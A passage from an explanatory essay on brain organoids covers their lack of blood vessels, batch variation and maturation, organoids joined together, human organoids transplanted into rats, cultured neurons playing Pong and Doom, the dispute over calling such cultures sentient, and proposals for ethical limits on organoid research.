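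### Blood, batches, age and a missing body

An organoid has no blood vessels, and oxygen can soak through only a thin layer of tissue. *Applications of multiphoton microscopy in imaging cerebral and retinal organoids* explains that as the organoid grows, the cells at its core become likely to die. *Brain Organoids* puts the start of this problem at about 24 weeks. Stirring the liquid or slicing the organoid helps. Organoids lack vessels partly because vessels come from a different layer of the embryo, and the second step of the method steers cells away from that layer. To replace some of the missing cells, biologists have engineered stem cells to switch on a gene called *ETV2*. *‘Consciousnessoids’* reports that some of these cells formed a network like blood vessels and helped the organoids mature. But most such networks carry no flowing fluid, according to *Cell Replacement Therapy for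 Brain Repair*.

Organoids also vary. In Lancaster's original method, the cells determine which regions form, so two organoids from the same batch can differ considerably, and batches differ even more. Other laboratories reduce the variation by adding signals that direct the tissue towards one region, such as the front of the cortex. In 2019, Silvia Velasco, Paola Arlotta and colleagues reported that with one of these guided methods, 95 percent of organoids contained nearly the same mix of cell types. These methods require the builder to know which signals to add, and when. Sharf's team found sequences in organoids from two laboratories that used different methods and cell lines, so that result, at least, doesn't depend on a single batch.

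Recent work suggests that organoids keep maturing slowly past the fetal stage, although critics often say they stop there. *Cell Replacement Therapy for Brain Repair* reports that the gene activity and cell shapes of organoids 250 to 300 days old generally resemble those of a brain after birth. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* describes organoids that kept firing for at least two years, with a molecular age that matched their calendar age. The cells evidently mature at the normal human pace even outside a body, so an organoid that matched a ten-year-old's cortex might take ten years to grow. It also might not work like one, because gene activity can reach the right stage in tissue whose circuits have never received the input that normally shapes them.

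An organoid has no body, so it has no senses and nothing to move. In 2019, Lancaster's laboratory placed slices of human organoid beside a piece of mouse spinal cord with muscle still attached. Axons grew from the organoid into the cord and made the muscle contract.

### Joined organoids and human tissue in rats

Most of the cortex's inhibitory neurons form in the lower part of the forebrain and then travel into the cortex. In 2017, Fikri Birey, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford grew the two regions as separate organoids and pressed them together. *‘Consciousnessoids’* describes how the inhibitory neurons moved into the cortical organoid in jumps, as they do in a fetus, and formed working circuits with its excitatory neurons. The researchers had to know which two regions to join, but they didn't have to guide the neurons.

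Pașca's laboratory has since made longer chains. In 2025 it joined four organoids to imitate the pathway that carries touch and pain signals to the brain. The organoids represented sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex. When the researchers exposed the sensory end to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, activity spread through the chain.

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues at the same laboratory placed human organoids in the touch-sensing cortex of newborn rats that lacked the immune cells to reject them. The rats' blood vessels grew into the human tissue, which expanded about ninefold in three months and could fill a third of one hemisphere. Its neurons grew larger and more branched than neurons of the same age in a dish, and some responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers.

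Revah and colleagues then tested whether the human neurons could affect what a rat did. They gave the neurons a protein that makes them fire under blue light, and rewarded the rats with water when a blue light shone on the implant. After about two weeks of training, the rats licked the spout far more often under blue light than under red, which doesn't activate the protein. So signals from the human tissue reached circuits that guide the rat's behaviour. But a rat can learn to use almost any signal it can detect as a cue for water, and the test doesn't show that the implant did the normal work of a rat's cortex. (In their *Author Correction* of August 2026, the researchers replaced one picture because the original figure showed the same image for two different brain areas.)

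Other transplants have had similar results. *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice* reports that organoids in adult mice responded to visual stimuli much as the surrounding cortex did. A 2026 review, *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology*, finds that transplanted tissue matures further than tissue of the same age in a dish. The rat or mouse supplies blood, hormones, supporting cells and senses, which its own developmental program built. Researchers can use these without understanding them any better than they understand the organoid.

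### A layer of neurons that plays Pong

Other builders have tried to give cultured neurons a task. The best-known system, DishBrain, comes from the Australian company Cortical Labs. It uses flat layers of cells rather than organoids, with roughly a million cells on each chip, according to *Playing Brains*. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected these layers to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball.

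The ball's position determined which of eight electrodes sent pulses to the cells and how fast. The computer read the cells' activity in two other areas. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief pulse. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of random pulses before the ball started again. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that a nervous system acts to make its input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random pulses.

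The team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. The average rally became longer for 9 cultures of mouse neurons and 11 of human neurons. It did not when the chip held no cells, when the neurons moved the paddle without any information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. The human cultures began with shorter rallies than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was catching up, but by the end both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every comparison group.

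In a second experiment, the researchers changed what happened after a miss. Rallies grew longer over the session when a miss was followed by random pulses, but not when it was followed by silence or when the ball simply bounced on. This shows that information about the ball wasn't enough, and that the consequences of a miss mattered. But when the team followed cultures over three days, it found no significant improvement from one day to the next, so whatever changed within a session did not build up as a skill normally does.

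The cells may be able to do this without anything like an understanding of the game. If random pulses disrupt the firing patterns that lead to misses, and hits leave patterns intact, then the patterns that produce hits will last longer. That would still be a real effect of feedback on living neurons. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre (*expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons*, 2022) that the work was robust and interesting but unsurprising, since neurons in a brain also adjust to their input. She called the results "simple" circuit responses.

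Most of the dispute was over the word "sentience" in the title. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, disputed the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the word in a modest sense and had defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits would come close to meeting that definition. Most readers take "sentience" to mean a capacity to feel, so the title still suggests that capacity even though the paper defines the word differently.

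In a later study, *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues looked in organoids for components needed for learning, such as connections that change strength after stimulation. Another later paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared DishBrain with standard learning algorithms and found that the cells did better when both had only a short time to play. Those algorithms usually practise for far longer, so the result concerns how quickly the cells learn, not how well they can eventually play.

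In February 2026 Cortical Labs showed a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game *Doom*. Their character often dies. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, paired the neurons with a conventional learning program that turns the game into electrical pulses and the neurons' spikes back into moves. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) cites Cole's warning in his notes that the program tends to take over the decisions. But Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons and program together did better than the program alone.

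That comparison would not settle the matter, because spikes could help the program without carrying decisions. A better test would feed the program random or previously recorded spikes and compare the scores. Cole built in ways to run such tests. The virtual fly raised the same difficulty.

### Using a genome without reading it

Lancaster's team did not know how a genome produces cortical layers, but they grew organoids that formed them, at least in part. A builder evidently doesn't need to understand a developmental program to obtain some of its results, which refutes one reading of the scaffolding argument.

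But the team succeeded only because it started with cells that already contain the program for growing this tissue and carry it out. The method specifies which liquid to use and on which day to change it. That isn't enough information to write software that grows a similar structure.

Organoids also show that a genome and the cell around it are not enough to build an organised brain. The cells form a jumble of brain tissue patches because they lack the signals that neighbouring tissues supply in an embryo. These signals are part of the "input" in the formula for the shortest description of a brain. In each attempt to supply them, researchers have needed either more knowledge, as in the guided methods, or another organism, as in the rat experiments.

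Unlike a pregnancy, this method lets biologists change one gene, grow the tissue again and see what goes wrong. The microcephaly experiment did something similar by comparing tissue grown from a patient's cells with tissue grown from other people's. Biologists can grow the tissue without understanding the genome's program, and doing so is one of the better ways to start learning how the program works.

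### Whether such tissue could feel

If the right cells in the right arrangement are enough for experience, a builder who doesn't understand the tissue might unknowingly produce something that suffers. The usual evidence of feeling is behaviour, such as guarding a wound or giving up a reward to avoid pain, and an organoid has no behaviour to observe.

Electrical activity is a poor substitute, because two tissues can produce similar waves and differ in almost everything else. In 2019, according to The Scientist's *human cortical organoids make brain waves*, researchers found that waves in organoids grew more complex with age, and drew parallels with recordings from preterm infants. Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini suggested a more specific test in 2018. Doctors can send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how far a computer can compress the response. The response is complex,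 and so compresses badly, in people who are awake or dreaming, and it is much simpler in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. Something similar might work on an organoid. But researchers checked the measure on people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious, which tissue in a dish cannot do.

Many researchers think current organoids are a long way from sentience. They lack the organisation of a brain, receive no input from a body, and mostly have no working loop between cortex and thalamus, which several theories link to awareness. Kagan told Scientific American that his cultures are not even as complex as an insect. He can't have meant the number of cells, since a DishBrain culture has several times as many as a fruit fly has neurons. Unlike the culture's neurons, the fly's are organised to keep an animal fed and out of danger. Cell count alone can therefore overstate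 or understate the risk of sentience.

The US National Academies took a similar view in a 2021 report on neural organoids and transplants. The committee thought organoids were extremely unlikely to have anything recognisable as consciousness or pain in the foreseeable future, and saw no reason at present to treat them differently from other human tissue in a dish. It said this judgement should be revisited as organoids become more complex. For animals with human transplants, the committee relied mainly on existing animal-welfare rules but asked for closer attention to signs of pain and changes in behaviour.

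The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts most organoid research from specialised ethical review in its guidelines, which it rewrote in 2021 and updated in 2025. It finds no biological evidence that neural organoids are conscious or feel pain, but it warns researchers to watch for new ethical issues when they grow organoids for a long time or join several together, as they have in much of the recent work.

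The philosopher Jonathan Birch wants people to agree in advance on what should trigger restrictions on organoid research. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to work out what might harm it. He proposes treating an organoid as a candidate once it has a brainstem, or an artificial substitute, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Research on such organoids would need safeguards comparable to those for animal research, and he thinks a moratorium or a ban should be among the options.

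Birch's rule has a reasonable basis. Some theories place the origin of feeling in the brainstem and nearby structures, and most people who think feeling depends on the cortex accept that the brainstem has to keep the cortex awake. A laboratory could also check whether the rule applies. But it would not cover a joined organoid that carried signals from sensory neurons to a cortex with no brainstem. The rule will also seem too permissive to anyone who thinks a cortex could have brief experiences without being kept awake in the usual way. An organoid transplanted into a rat is connected to a brainstem from the start, although the brainstem is the rat's.
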